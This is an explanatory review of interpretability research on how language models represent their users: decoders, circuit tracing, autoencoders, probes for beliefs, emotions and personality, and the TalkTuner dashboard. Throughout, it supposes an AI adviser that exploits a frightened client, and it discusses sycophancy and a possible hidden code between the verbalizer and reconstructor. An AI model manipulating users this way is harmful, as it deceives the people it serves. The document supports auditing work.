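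Llama-3.1-8B often answered direct multiple-choice questions about its user well, particularly about traits less sensitive than gender. The decoder's main advantage was flexibility. The researchers held six attributes out of its training, including age group, religion and marital status, and it generally read unfamiliar attributes at least as well as the model answered open-ended questions about them. The exception was a test set called SelfDescribe, in which short first-person descriptions hint at a country, occupation or religion. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' more general data was close to perfect on that set, so a decoder doesn't always need training on user traits to read them.

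### Changing the model through its decoder

To test control, Choi and colleagues ran the decoder in reverse. Suppose the subject model represents a user as living in Switzerland and the target is Lebanon. GPT-5.1 wrote ten question-and-answer pairs that would be correct if the model assumed Lebanon. The researchers then altered the activations in 20 small steps, each of which made the decoder more likely to give those answers. Leaving out the refinements of their optimiser, each step is

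$$h_{t+1} = h_t + \eta\, \nabla_h \log p_{\text{decoder}}(\text{target answers} \mid \text{questions},\ h_t)$$

where $h_t$ is the set of activations after $t$ steps and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Finally, they put the altered activations back into the subject model and examined its output.

One decoder read a single middle layer, layer 15, and another read every layer. Neither was clearly better at reading traits, but edits made through the one-layer decoder had little effect on the subject model, while edits through the all-layer decoder usually produced the target value.

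A likely reason is that an edit at layer 15 leaves the original trait in the layers below it. A decoder can read the trait at a middle layer because the residual stream for the user's message has accumulated enough information by then. But when the subject model writes its reply, each layer draws on what the same layer holds for earlier tokens, so the reply can still pick up the original trait from the lower layers unless every layer is edited.

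The edit may also exploit the decoder. Each step is chosen to change the decoder's answer as much as possible, and the subject model may not respond to that change. Under the one-layer design, the decoder's answer switched to the new value while the model's behaviour lagged behind.

The researchers built a third decoder that read the keys and values at every layer, which later tokens use to look up information from earlier ones. It read traits about as well as the others but steered as badly as the one-layer version. So where the edit is made matters as well as how many layers it covers, and the study doesn't settle why.

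The control results also come from a narrow kind of output. The researchers tested control on SelfDescribe, where the user asks for a Wikipedia-style infobox about themselves. For gender, success meant that the model became more likely to write "male" after "gender =". For other traits, it meant that the rest of the infobox fitted the new value. This shows that the edit changes what the model writes about the user, but not that it would change advice about money or health.

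The study also measured whether the decoder's answer and the model's behaviour changed together. At each of the 20 steps, the researchers multiplied the probabilities that the decoder and the subject model assigned to the same value, then averaged the products. The all-layer decoder scored well for gender and less well for other traits. However, this is a poor test of agreement, because if both probabilities stayed at 0.5 throughout, they would agree perfectly but score only 0.25. Some of the weaker scores may therefore be due to the model changing slowly rather than the decoder misreading it.

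### Tracing a trait to individual neurons

A decoder's answer doesn't show which parts of the subject model produced the activations it read. Circuit tracing tries to find them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, trace outputs to neurons, which are the individual intermediate values that a layer computes before adding its result to the residual stream. They score each neuron by

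$$\text{attribution}(v) = v(x) \times \frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $v(x)$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ is the model's score for some output, such as the word "France". The second factor estimates how much that score would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.3 contributes about 0.6. To make the estimates more reliable, the researchers calculate the slopes on a simplified copy of the network, in which they freeze the nonlinear steps at their current values.

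The neurons with the highest scores form the circuit. The researchers check the circuit by replacing the activation of every neuron outside it with that neuron's average and seeing whether the model's behaviour stays the same. When the task was to match a verb to a singular or plural subject, a circuit of about 200 neurons reproduced Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour almost perfectly.

Arora and colleagues extended circuit tracing to user traits, and Choi and colleagues used the same approach to check their decoder. They traced SelfDescribe examples, such as one in which the user can't start the day without a bowl of kimchi jjigae, and picked out by hand 14 neurons for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then forced these neurons towards extreme values while the model read a similar description, and had it fill in the "country" line of the infobox. The harder they pushed the France neurons,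 the more likely the model was to write "France". The decoder's answers changed accordingly, although it had not been trained on such interventions.

This is better evidence for the decoder than the edits made through it, because the researchers chose the neurons without using the decoder. The one-layer decoder tracked the changes as well as the all-layer one, so it seems to be weaker at producing edits but not at reading. The researchers also pushed the neurons only while the model was reading the user's message, so it is less likely that the neurons simply triggered the word "France" while the model was writing.

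Circuit tracing needs a specific output to trace, so someone inspecting an adviser must already suspect something. The neurons' labels are also unreliable. Arora and colleagues found a neuron that pushes the model towards sums ending in 7, but an automatic labelling system had described it as responding to years in discussions of US presidents and history. An inspector who searched the labels for "anxious" or "lonely" could easily miss the relevant neurons.

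### Answers that come with a list of concepts

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) makes a decoder's answers easier to check by restricting its input. An encoder compares each activation with a dictionary of 32,768 directions, called concepts, and passes on only the 16 strongest matches. The decoder receives those concepts and the inspector's question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

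The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder on ordinary web text, cutting each passage into three pieces of 16 tokens. The subject model, Llama-3.1-8B, processed the first two pieces, the encoder compressed its activations on the second, and the decoder learned to predict the third. This stage needs no labels because the third piece is the correct answer. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on 78 of the 80 SynthSys attributes, holding out gender and age for testing.

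After little training on web text, the system identified gender and age poorly, but from 36 million tokens onwards it roughly matched a LatentQA decoder that had access to all the activations. Sixteen concepts per token were therefore enough to represent these two traits, provided the encoder learned its concepts together with the decoder. A dictionary trained separately did much worse.

An inspector can compare the active concepts with the model's answer. In one test, a system prompt described the user as a woman, and the user asked about brain fog. The active concepts included one for words like "her", "girl" and "she". In another, the system prompt implied that the user was male, and the descriptions of the relevant concepts mentioned the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Nobody in the conversation had either name, so the inspector has to infer that the names stand for a male user.

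Vague descriptions can make this check seem stronger than it is. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder attributed about half of the refusals to worry about legal liability. In 48 of 50 cases, a strongly active concept had a description that mentioned legal or formal contexts. Huang and colleagues count this as independent support, but the same description also mentioned full stops and references to future events. To know whether the concept supports the decoder's explanation, one would have to check how often it is active on harmless requests.

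### Descriptions without a question

All of these methods need an inspector to supply a question or choose an output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove that requirement. Their method, developed at Anthropic, uses two language models. The verbalizer receives one activation, meaning the whole list of numbers for one token at one layer, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the list. Training reduces the average error

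$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the original activation, $V(h)$ is the verbalizer's text and $R$ is the reconstructor. If the text leaves out something important, the rebuilt activation will be wrong. The verbalizer therefore learns by trial and error, with a higher reward for texts that allow a closer reconstruction.

The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained:

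$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the text misses a fair amount.

The error term doesn't require readable English, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled even as the score improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised it for drifting too far. They tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

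The starting summaries may have biased the verbalizer. They came from a prompt asking Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model "must be thinking about" at the end of a passage, so the verbalizer began by imitating one model's ideas about how models think. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases and that they did not study them carefully.

The descriptions mention traits of the user, such as gender and occupation, when a reader could infer them from the context. Across Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the descriptions became more informative during training, as measured by tests with known answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on all of these tests. The results show that the descriptions recover information from the activations, but not that they reveal anything an attentive reader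 of the conversation would miss.

### The user who was taken for a Russian speaker

One example of a decoded assumption about a user comes from Anthropic's checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early training versions sometimes answered in Russian, Spanish or Arabic when the prompt was entirely in English. One prompt that drew a Russian reply mentioned vodka. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and they suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

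They then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. In every conversation, the language of the eventual reply appeared persistently in the descriptions well before the model began to use it. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the verbalizer was not naming languages at random.

The pattern led the researchers to suspect that some prompts in the training data had been translated from Russian into English while their answers were left in Russian. Such examples would teach the model to look for faint signs of Russian in English text. The researchers searched the data and found examples of this kind.

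This discovery is evidence for the reading that doesn't depend on the method, and few of the other results have such evidence. It also shows why it helps not to need a question, since an inspector would have had little reason to ask whether the model thought an English-speaking user was Russian. It is less certain what the model represented. The faulty data would teach a network to detect that a *text* came from Russian, which it could do without representing anything about the *person*. The verbalizer described a belief about the user's native language, but we would expect a Russian reply either way.

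### Invented details

The descriptions also contain claims that are plainly false. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't include. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this confabulation. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 check claims against the original text and found three patterns:

- Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names, quotations or other details.
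- Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this was too noisy to test a single claim.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, so more training of the same kind may not cure it.

These patterns concern claims about the text, which anyone can check. An inspector cares about claims like "the model regards this client as easily frightened", which no passage in the conversation can confirm. Repetition and generality may also be signs of reliability for these claims, but the study doesn't test that. The descriptions are written by a full language model, which could infer things from an activation that the subject model never inferred itself. A linear probe is much less able to do this.

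Decoders that answer questions can also give made-up answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such decoders, rewording a question shifted scores by up to ten percentage points. They argue that a question also gives the decoder a cue. If an inspector asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the decoder can give a plausible answer from the question alone. An unprompted mention of Russian is harder to explain away. They caution that their training recipe was minimal and probably made these problems worse.

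To test a description, the researchers change some words, run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor, and use the difference between the two activations as a steering vector. In one case, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to end a rhyme with "rabbit". When the researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description and steered with the difference, the model often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though the method worked only about half the time. An inspector could in principle edit "anxious" to "calm" in the same way and see whether the advice changed, but this use is untested because the paper's demonstrations concern rhymes and rewards.

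### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it can report | How researchers checked it | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering decoder (Choi and colleagues) | Activations and tens of thousands of examples labelled by revealed belief | Answers to open questions, including about traits absent from its training | Agreement with revealed beliefs; edits to activations; neuron interventions | Llama-3.1-70B |
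| Predictive concept decoder (Huang and colleagues) | Activations, web text, then labelled examples | Answers, plus the concepts behind them | Questions about two held-out traits; comparison of answers with concepts | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Natural language autoencoder (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Activations from general text and two further language models, but no trait labels | Free descriptions of whatever is prominent in an activation | Reconstruction error; tests with known answers; training data; edited descriptions | Claude Mythos Preview in one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 for most results |
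| Neuron-level circuit tracing (Arora and colleagues) | Full access to the network and a chosen output | Which neurons push towards that output | Averaging out or amplifying neurons | Llama-3.1-8B for user traits, Gemma 2 9B for grammar |

All four methods need access to the network's internals, so outsiders can apply them to open models but depend on the developer for a closed model like Claude. Computation is also a constraint. Further training of an autoencoder for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors, and each description is about 500 tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a conversation longer than about 10,000 tokens. Someone inspecting a long consultation would have to choose which moments to read, and could miss the one where the adviser's assumption about the client appeared.

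Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use the descriptions to generate hypotheses, which they then test by other means. Someone checking an AI adviser could read the descriptions at a few points in its reply and, if several mention a frightened client, alter that assumption to see whether the argument changes.

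## Beliefs, emotions, trust and personality

A client's age, gender and income are only slightly useful to an adviser who wants to exploit him. An adviser trying to talk an anxious man into an annuity would find it far more useful to know what the man already believes about annuities, what he fears about retirement, whether he checks an AI system's claims, and whether he is more convinced by figures or by a neighbour's story.

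Demographics are a poor guide to what someone believes. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa et al., 2025) used data from Debate.org, where people filled in a profile and voted for one side in debates. The study turned the votes of 5,775 users into statements such as "I disagree with the following: Climate change is a hoax." Nine open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then predicted each user's most recent votes, about a fifth of the total, from different kinds of background information. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "agree" and "disagree", so random guessing gets about 0.5.

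| What the model knew about the user | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.505 |
| Profile (age, gender, income, religion and so on) | 0.560 |
| Earlier votes | 0.565 |
| Both | 0.578 |

The best model, Phi-4, reached only 0.635 with both. Profiles helped with politics and religion but added little for sports and entertainment, where earlier votes were more useful. In one example, the model reasoned from a man's "established atheism" although his profile described him as agnostic. These models are small, so a larger one might do better, and some of the debates are on unusual topics, such as whether bishops are better than knights in chess. Still, an inspector can't assume that a model that represents a client's demographics also represents his opinions, so she has to look for the opinions separately.

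### Thirteen attributes in 128 numbers

Holmov and colleagues' Belief Self-Distillation is the broadest attempt to read how a model represents its user's attitudes, mood and way of thinking. It covers eight such attributes and five demographic ones.

| Attribute | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Gender | male, female, non-binary |
| Continent | Europe, Asia, Africa, North America, South America, Australia |
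| Education | school, university |
| Political orientation | apolitical, centre, green, left, right |
| Income | low, middle, high |
| Trust in AI | sceptical, trusting |
| Tolerance of AI errors | low, high |
| Interaction style | transactional, conversational, hostile |
| Intent | benign, adversarial |
| Complexity of reasoning | simple, moderate, sophisticated |
| Truth-seeking | truth-seeking, confirmation-seeking, persuasion-seeking |
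| Emotional state | neutral, stressed, frustrated, angry, sad, excited |
| Preferred evidence | anecdotal, intuitive, empirical, theoretical |

An adviser that represented a client as trusting, eager for confirmation and fond of anecdotes would have much of the information it needed to choose an argument that would mislead him.

The researchers use the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user of each conversation as the training target, so they don't need to know anything about the real users. Their dataset has about 58,000 conversations. Roughly 27,000 are real chats, and the rest are adversarial prompts, which they added because hostile users are rare in ordinary chats.

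The method uses two identical copies of the language model, a teacher and a student, whose weights never change:

1. The teacher reads a conversation, and software saves its activations at the last token of one layer, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. A learned matrix $A$ compresses this list to 128 numbers, the user vector.
3. The student receives a multiple-choice question about the user but never sees the conversation. A second learned matrix, $B$, expands the user vector to 4,096 numbers again, and software adds them to the student's activations.
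4. The student answers. An algorithm adjusts $A$ and $B$ to bring its probabilities closer to the ones that the model gave when it had the whole conversation.

In symbols, the first three steps are

$$v = A\,h_{\text{teacher}}, \qquad h'_{\text{student}} = h_{\text{student}} + Bv$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c,a}\left[\sum_{k} b_k \log \frac{b_k}{\hat{b}_k}\right]$$

where $c$ is a conversation, $a$ an attribute, $b_k$ the probability that the fully informed model gives to value $k$, and $\hat{b}_k$ the probability that the student gives to it. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when they match. Suppose the informed model puts 0.8 on "trusting" and 0.2 on "sceptical". A student that answers 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of about 0.19, and one that answers 0.75 and 0.25 has a loss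 of about 0.007.

Since the student never sees the conversation, anything it gets right about this particular user must have come through the 128 numbers.

### What the user vector contains

Holmov and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the model's multiple-choice answers from the user vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, these probes had a macro F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for probes on the full activations and 0.32 for probes on random vectors. The results for Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B were similar, so compressing the activations into the user vector loses little of the information a linear probe could use.

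The researchers asked each question in several wordings, with the options in different positions. On average, a given version agreed with the majority answer only 72% to 78% of the time. Agreement was highest for questions about the user's intent, at 92% to 95%. A reading of what evidence someone prefers therefore depends partly on how the researcher asked the question.

Multiple-choice questions also force the model to pick an answer about traits it may not have inferred while replying to the user. For example, it must choose whether someone who asked for a cake recipe prefers empirical or anecdotal evidence. The study has no text-only baseline, so we don't know how well a classifier could have predicted the same answers from the user's words.

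### Stated traits and natural conversation

Many probing studies use prompts that state the user's traits outright or give obvious hints. Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained this way still work on natural conversations. They wrote sentences such as "I don't really trust AI answers", put each one in front of an unrelated request, and trained probes on the resulting activations. For Llama, these probes had a macro F1 of 0.99 on further examples of the same kind but only 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance was about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the examples with stated traits.

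The 0.99 is less impressive than it looks, because a probe could score almost perfectly by recognising the sentences about the user. There were only four of these sentences for each value of an attribute, and the test used new requests but repeated the sentences from training.

The 0.43 may also overstate the failure, because the two tests defined the right answer differently. In the tests with stated traits, it was what the user had said. In natural conversations, it was the model's answer to the multiple-choice questions. A probe could score lower because it reads natural conversations badly or because the two standards disagree, and the comparison can't distinguish these. But the comparison gives an inspector good reason to distrust a probe that has only worked on stated traits, since few clients say outright that they are easily frightened.

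### Changing what the model assumes

To change an assumption, the researchers subtracted the average user vector for one value from the average for another (for instance, "sceptical" from "trusting") and added the difference to the model's activations through $B$. They then asked the multiple-choice questions again and counted how many answers flipped. They did this with 50 conversations for each of 86 pairs of values, and reported each method at its most effective strength.

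| Model | Through the user vector | Ordinary steering | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

It also matters where the change enters the activations. With the same user vector, the learned $B$ worked better than a random matrix for 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama, 62 in Qwen and 71 in OLMo.

Part of the advantage over ordinary steering exists because the algorithm trained $B$ to change answers to multiple-choice questions, which is what the flip rate measures. Ordinary steering had no such training. For free text, Holmov and colleagues give examples, such as a story with a different protagonist or a different film recommendation, but no rate. A 78% flip rate therefore doesn't mean that 78% of advice would change. Changing the user's inferred intent did change how often Llama refused harmful requests,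 so the user vector affects at least one kind of behaviour outside the questions.

The edits are also imprecise. Targeting one attribute in Llama flipped the answers about the other twelve 37% of the time on average. If an inspector switches the model's picture of a client from "sceptical" to "trusting" and the advice changes, the cause may be that the edit also changed the model's picture of his income or mood.

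### One axis for trust, patience and good faith

Some of this spillover occurs because the models represent different assumptions about the user along similar directions. The researchers compared the directions that turn a sceptical user into a trusting one, an adversarial user into a benign one, a hostile user into a conversational one, and a user with little patience for errors into a more patient one. The average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.91, which corresponds to an angle of about 24 degrees. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 means that they are at right angles.

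A probe for trust may be detecting the model's general impression that the user is friendly and harmless. This is a serious problem for someone inspecting an adviser, because a polite client who checks every figure could get the same reading as one who checks nothing, and only the second is easy to exploit.

The overlap may come partly from the data. More than half of the conversations are adversarial prompts, and the model may well represent the users who wrote them as hostile, distrustful and impatient at once. Data with more polite sceptics might reduce the overlap, but nobody has tried this.

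The user vectors also resemble one another closely. Their average cosine similarity to the mean vector is between 0.89 and 0.92, and Holmov and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of a vector is specific to the user. They call the mean vector the "default user". In all three models, the probes classify this user as a middle-income European man who is apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign, but their confidence is high only for "benign".

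This default depends on how it is measured. Choi and colleagues studied Llama-3.1-8B's replies and found that it tends to assume the user is American and that its stories about the user almost always have a female main character. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that their default probably reflects the chats they used. An inspector who used the mean vector as a neutral baseline would be comparing her client with a specific, rather arbitrary male user.

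The differences between users also follow a similar pattern across the three models. The researchers fitted a rotation that maps one model's user vectors onto another's, then tested it on conversations where the two models disagreed about the user. The second model's probe read the first model's belief from the rotated vector in 53% to 54% of cases, against 30% for a random rotation. An outsider can't use this method to inspect a closed adviser through an open model, because fitting the rotation requires activations from both.

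### What the user thinks is true

Political orientation is the only one of the 13 attributes that covers the user's beliefs about the world. An AI adviser could do a good deal of harm by exploiting other beliefs. For example, if it represents a client as wrongly believing that he can withdraw his money at any time, it can let him go on believing that.

Most research on this subject concerns characters in stories. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave models short scenes about people who either notice a change or miss it. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each scene with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and trained probes to predict whether the statement was true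 and whether Noor would think so.

The activations came from attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. In Mistral-7B, the activations of many heads could be used to tell whether the statement was true. Most heads predicted what Noor thought no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

Zhu and colleagues report no text-only baseline. One based on word counts would probably do poorly here, because whether Noor accepts the statement depends on the combination of what it claims and what she saw.

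They also showed that the representation affects answers. They steered the heads in the direction that represents a character as holding a false belief, then asked what the character thought.

| Model | Character is mistaken | Character is right | Both versions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before steering | 0.33 | 0.95 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B, after steering | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, before steering | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
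| DeepSeek-7B, after steering | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

Random directions changed almost nothing. In Mistral, steering nearly doubled the share of scenes where the model answered both versions correctly. DeepSeek hardly improved by that measure, so steering seems mainly to have pushed it towards answering that the character was mistaken.

The same may not hold for users. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) found that models, now old, averaged 80.7% on questions about third parties' false beliefs but only 54.4% on questions about the user's own. They tended to correct the user's belief when asked only whether the user held it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes follow-up work in which representations of other people's beliefs grew more reliable with model size and instruction tuning, but still shifted with irrelevant changes in wording.

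Studies of sycophancy deal more directly with the user's own opinions. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* that a small set of attention heads in the early layers carries the user's stated opinion to the last token of the prompt, where it biases the answer. The same heads did this however the user phrased the opinion. Disabling them made the models much less sycophantic and left their factual accuracy largely intact. When a user pushed back without stating an opinion, for example by asking "Are you sure?", different heads suppressed the model's original answer.

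This is strong evidence that a user's stated belief shapes the reply, but the heads could be passing on the claim without representing anyone as holding it. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that a stated opinion triggered sycophancy whatever expertise the user claimed, which suggests that the models responded to the claim rather than to the user's standing. If so, an inspector could find nothing unusual in the model's picture of a client even when his opinion had swayed the reply.

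### Distress and other emotions

A client's fear would be especially useful to a dishonest adviser. *Auditing Support Strategies in LLMs through Grounded Multi-Turn Social Simulation* (2026) uses linear probes to detect distress, which is close to fear. The researchers trained the probes on social media posts that a language model had graded for distress using a written rubric. After each turn of a simulated conversation, the probes placed the user in one of three classes of distress.

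The probes' readings of distress were higher than people's ratings of the same posts. The study concludes that the model overestimates distress, but the probes were trained on another model's grades. If those grades were too high, the probes' readings would be too high as well, whatever the inspected model represents. Human ratings also can't replace a text-only baseline, because a post by a distressed person usually contains words that express distress.

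A probe like this shows only that distress can be read from the model's activations, not that the model's replies depend on it. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about emotion probes in general.

Some studies have also changed the activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how a model infers what a person in a described situation feels. Psychologists hold that emotions depend on appraisals, which are judgements about a situation, such as who is responsible for it. Strengthening the model's representation of the person as responsible shifted the emotion it inferred from sadness to guilt. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) reports directions for emotions that remain consistent across layers and languages and can steer a model towards a chosen emotion.

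Both studies concern emotion in text, which may not be the user's own. A woman who calmly asks how to comfort a grieving friend has written a sad message without being sad herself. A probe for sadness might respond to the message's topic, and an inspector could wrongly conclude that the adviser represents the woman as vulnerable. To rule out this error, the inspector would need to test the probe on conversations in which the user's mood differs from the mood of the topic.

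Behavioural evidence suggests that a user's emotions can make a model's answers worse. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to be warm. On the original questions, the warm versions' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher. When users expressed a false belief together with an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points. These figures measure only the answers, so they don't show whether the warm models represented users' feelings differently or deferred to them more readily.

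### Personality and the moment of persuasion

Psychologists often describe personality by five traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A probe for these traits is useful to an inspector only if it reads the model's view of the user's personality. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) trained probes on activations from Llama 3.3 70B while it answered as a character described in the prompt. Those probes measure the personality the model is acting out, not its view of the user.

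In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained three kinds of linear probe on Llama-3.2-3B's activations as it processed conversations between a persuader and a listener. GPT-4o wrote the conversations, about 100 for each label. The probes predict whether the listener is persuaded, whether the listener is high or low on each Big Five trait, and whether the persuader's strategy is logical, emotional or based on credibility. They ran the probes after every turn, which takes little extra compute because the activations already exist.

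The tests of the probes used two collections of conversations. In the first, people tried to persuade others to donate to charity, and the listeners had taken a personality test. In the second, language models played both parts. The charity conversations averaged 20 turns, counting both speakers, and the persuasion probe was most accurate on them near the middle, at turns 8, 10 and 12, when listeners usually said whether they would donate. On the conversations between language models, it was accurate only near the end, when the simulated listeners reached a decision.

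In one charity conversation, the probe's estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply when the listener said "I just can't see doing that", then rose again at "Have a nice day!" The probe detected the refusal but later wrongly scored courtesy as agreement. GPT-4.1 wrote some of the failed charity appeals because the original collection had too few, so the persuaded and unpersuaded groups may differ in who wrote them as well as in how they ended.

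The probes predicted listeners' extraversion scores on a personality test slightly better than asking a language model did, but they were worse at predicting conscientiousness and agreeableness. Jaipersaud and colleagues attribute this to how little a short conversation reveals about personality. A conversation about a donation, for example, may contain nothing that indicates whether someone is an introvert.

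The probes may also be measuring the tone of the conversation. Their personality readings changed within 20 turns, although a person's personality hardly changes in that time. In one conversation, the agreeableness reading dropped when the listener asked a clarifying question, and in another the neuroticism reading was highest while the listener explained that he didn't want to donate. Low agreeableness or high neuroticism readings in turns three to five identified many of the people who ended up refusing. That could mean disagreeable people are harder to persuade, or just that refusing sounds disagreeable. The opposite readings were poor at identifying those who agreed.

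GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about which strategy a passage used, so there was no firm standard for judging the strategy probe. The researchers instead compared the probe's overall pattern with GPT-4.1-Nano's and found that it was a closer match than the pattern they got by prompting Llama.

They then correlated the readings for personality and strategy. In both collections, emotional appeals went with more extraverted listeners. This could mean that persuaders chose their approach to suit the person, or that a cheerful conversation raised both readings, since both probes use the same model's activations. However, an independent analysis of the charity data found the same link between extraversion and emotional appeals.

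Jaipersaud and colleagues compared their probes with prompting but not with a text-only baseline, and they did no steering. Their results therefore show that probes can recover some information about the listener from the activations, with uneven accuracy, but not that this information affects the model's answers. Llama-3.2-3B was also only processing conversations that others had written. To test whether a model uses a listener's personality to persuade them, researchers would have to read the activations of the model doing the persuading and change what it represents about the listener.

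## Dashboards that show people what a chatbot assumes about them

Researchers usually keep readings of a user model to themselves, but Chen and colleagues built TalkTuner, a chat interface that shows them to the user, and observed how people used it. They called it a "design probe" (unrelated to a linear probe), meaning a rough but usable prototype for drawing out reactions and ideas. They didn't expect the readings to be perfect, and compared them to early fuel gauges, which swung about as the car moved but still showed drivers whether there was fuel in the tank.

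### What the user sees

The screen has an ordinary chat on the right and a panel on the left with four traits: age, socioeconomic status, education and gender. All four start as "unknown". As the conversation goes on, the panel updates to show the most likely value of each trait, with a bar and a percentage. A menu under each trait lists the other possible values.

The user can also change the readings. When she points at a bar, two arrows appear, one to pin that value at 100% and one to pin it at 0%. The chatbot then rewrites its answer. A woman who has asked what to wear to a party can pin "male" and read what the chatbot would have told a man. The pin stays in place until she removes it.

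Both numbers look more exact than they are. The percentage is a probability from a linear probe trained on role-played conversations. Pinning a trait steers the model along the control probe's direction, but this doesn't guarantee that the model will treat the user as certainly male.

### How people used it

Chen and colleagues recruited 19 people, 16 of them students or researchers and most with a background in science or technology. Each asked for advice on a trip, an exercise plan and an outfit for a friend's birthday party. They used a plain chatbot for one task, a version with the panel for another, and a full version with the panel and its controls for the third. The researchers randomised which task went with which version. Participants thought aloud as they worked, rated the plain and full versions in questionnaires, and gave a short interview at the end.

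Most participants liked the dashboard. On a seven-point scale, they gave average ratings of 6.11 for wanting to see the user model in future and 6.00 for wanting to use the controls. They were also significantly more willing to use the full version again than the plain chatbot. Novelty may explain some of this, since several had never thought that a chatbot might have a picture of them.

Nearly half the participants found biased answers, mostly by changing a trait and comparing the results. One man had asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives. When he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days, which the researchers had not expected. Another participant got much shorter answers after changing the education or status setting. Three people got fuller answers when they set their gender to male. A woman who had the same experience said it felt as if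 there was "an extra filter" over what the chatbot told her.

These discoveries need further testing, because an answer can change by chance when a chatbot writes it again, and steering one trait can disturb others. To show that the model gives women less detail, someone would have to repeat the comparison over many questions and also have the chatbot rewrite its answers with nothing changed, to see how much they vary anyway. Still, the participants found a kind of bias that the researchers had not thought to look for, which is a good reason to let outsiders try such a tool.

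The controls probably mattered more here than the display. If the man planning his holiday had seen only the word "low" on the panel, he could not have known that this assumption had shortened his holiday plan by two days.

Not every user wanted the stereotypes removed. The man to whom the chatbot kept suggesting dresses would have welcomed a stereotypical answer for men. Chen and colleagues conclude that letting such users control the chatbot's assumptions may suit them better than automatically removing all bias, but acknowledge that the answers individuals want may not serve society.

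### Wrong about the person, right about the model

The panel was 78% accurate after six turns, but a panel that always displayed "adult", "college" and "female" would have been 86% accurate, so the study doesn't show that the panel was good at working out people's age, education and gender. All 19 participants had a college degree, 11 were female, and 17 were between 18 and 34. The 86% figure assumes that the other two were under 65.

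The panel was also less accurate for women, with an average accuracy over all turns of 58.6%, compared with 70.4% for men. Accuracy improved steadily during the conversation for men but hardly at all for women. The panel showed two women as men with little schooling after one asked for camping ideas and the other mentioned that she owned no dresses. With so few participants, the gap could be due to chance.

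Whether these readings were failures depends on what the panel is for. Chen and colleagues saw several readings that were wrong about the person but right about the model's assumption, as with the man who was offered dresses. Retraining the panel to match users' real traits would raise its accuracy score, but it might stop showing the mistaken assumptions that lead to bad advice.

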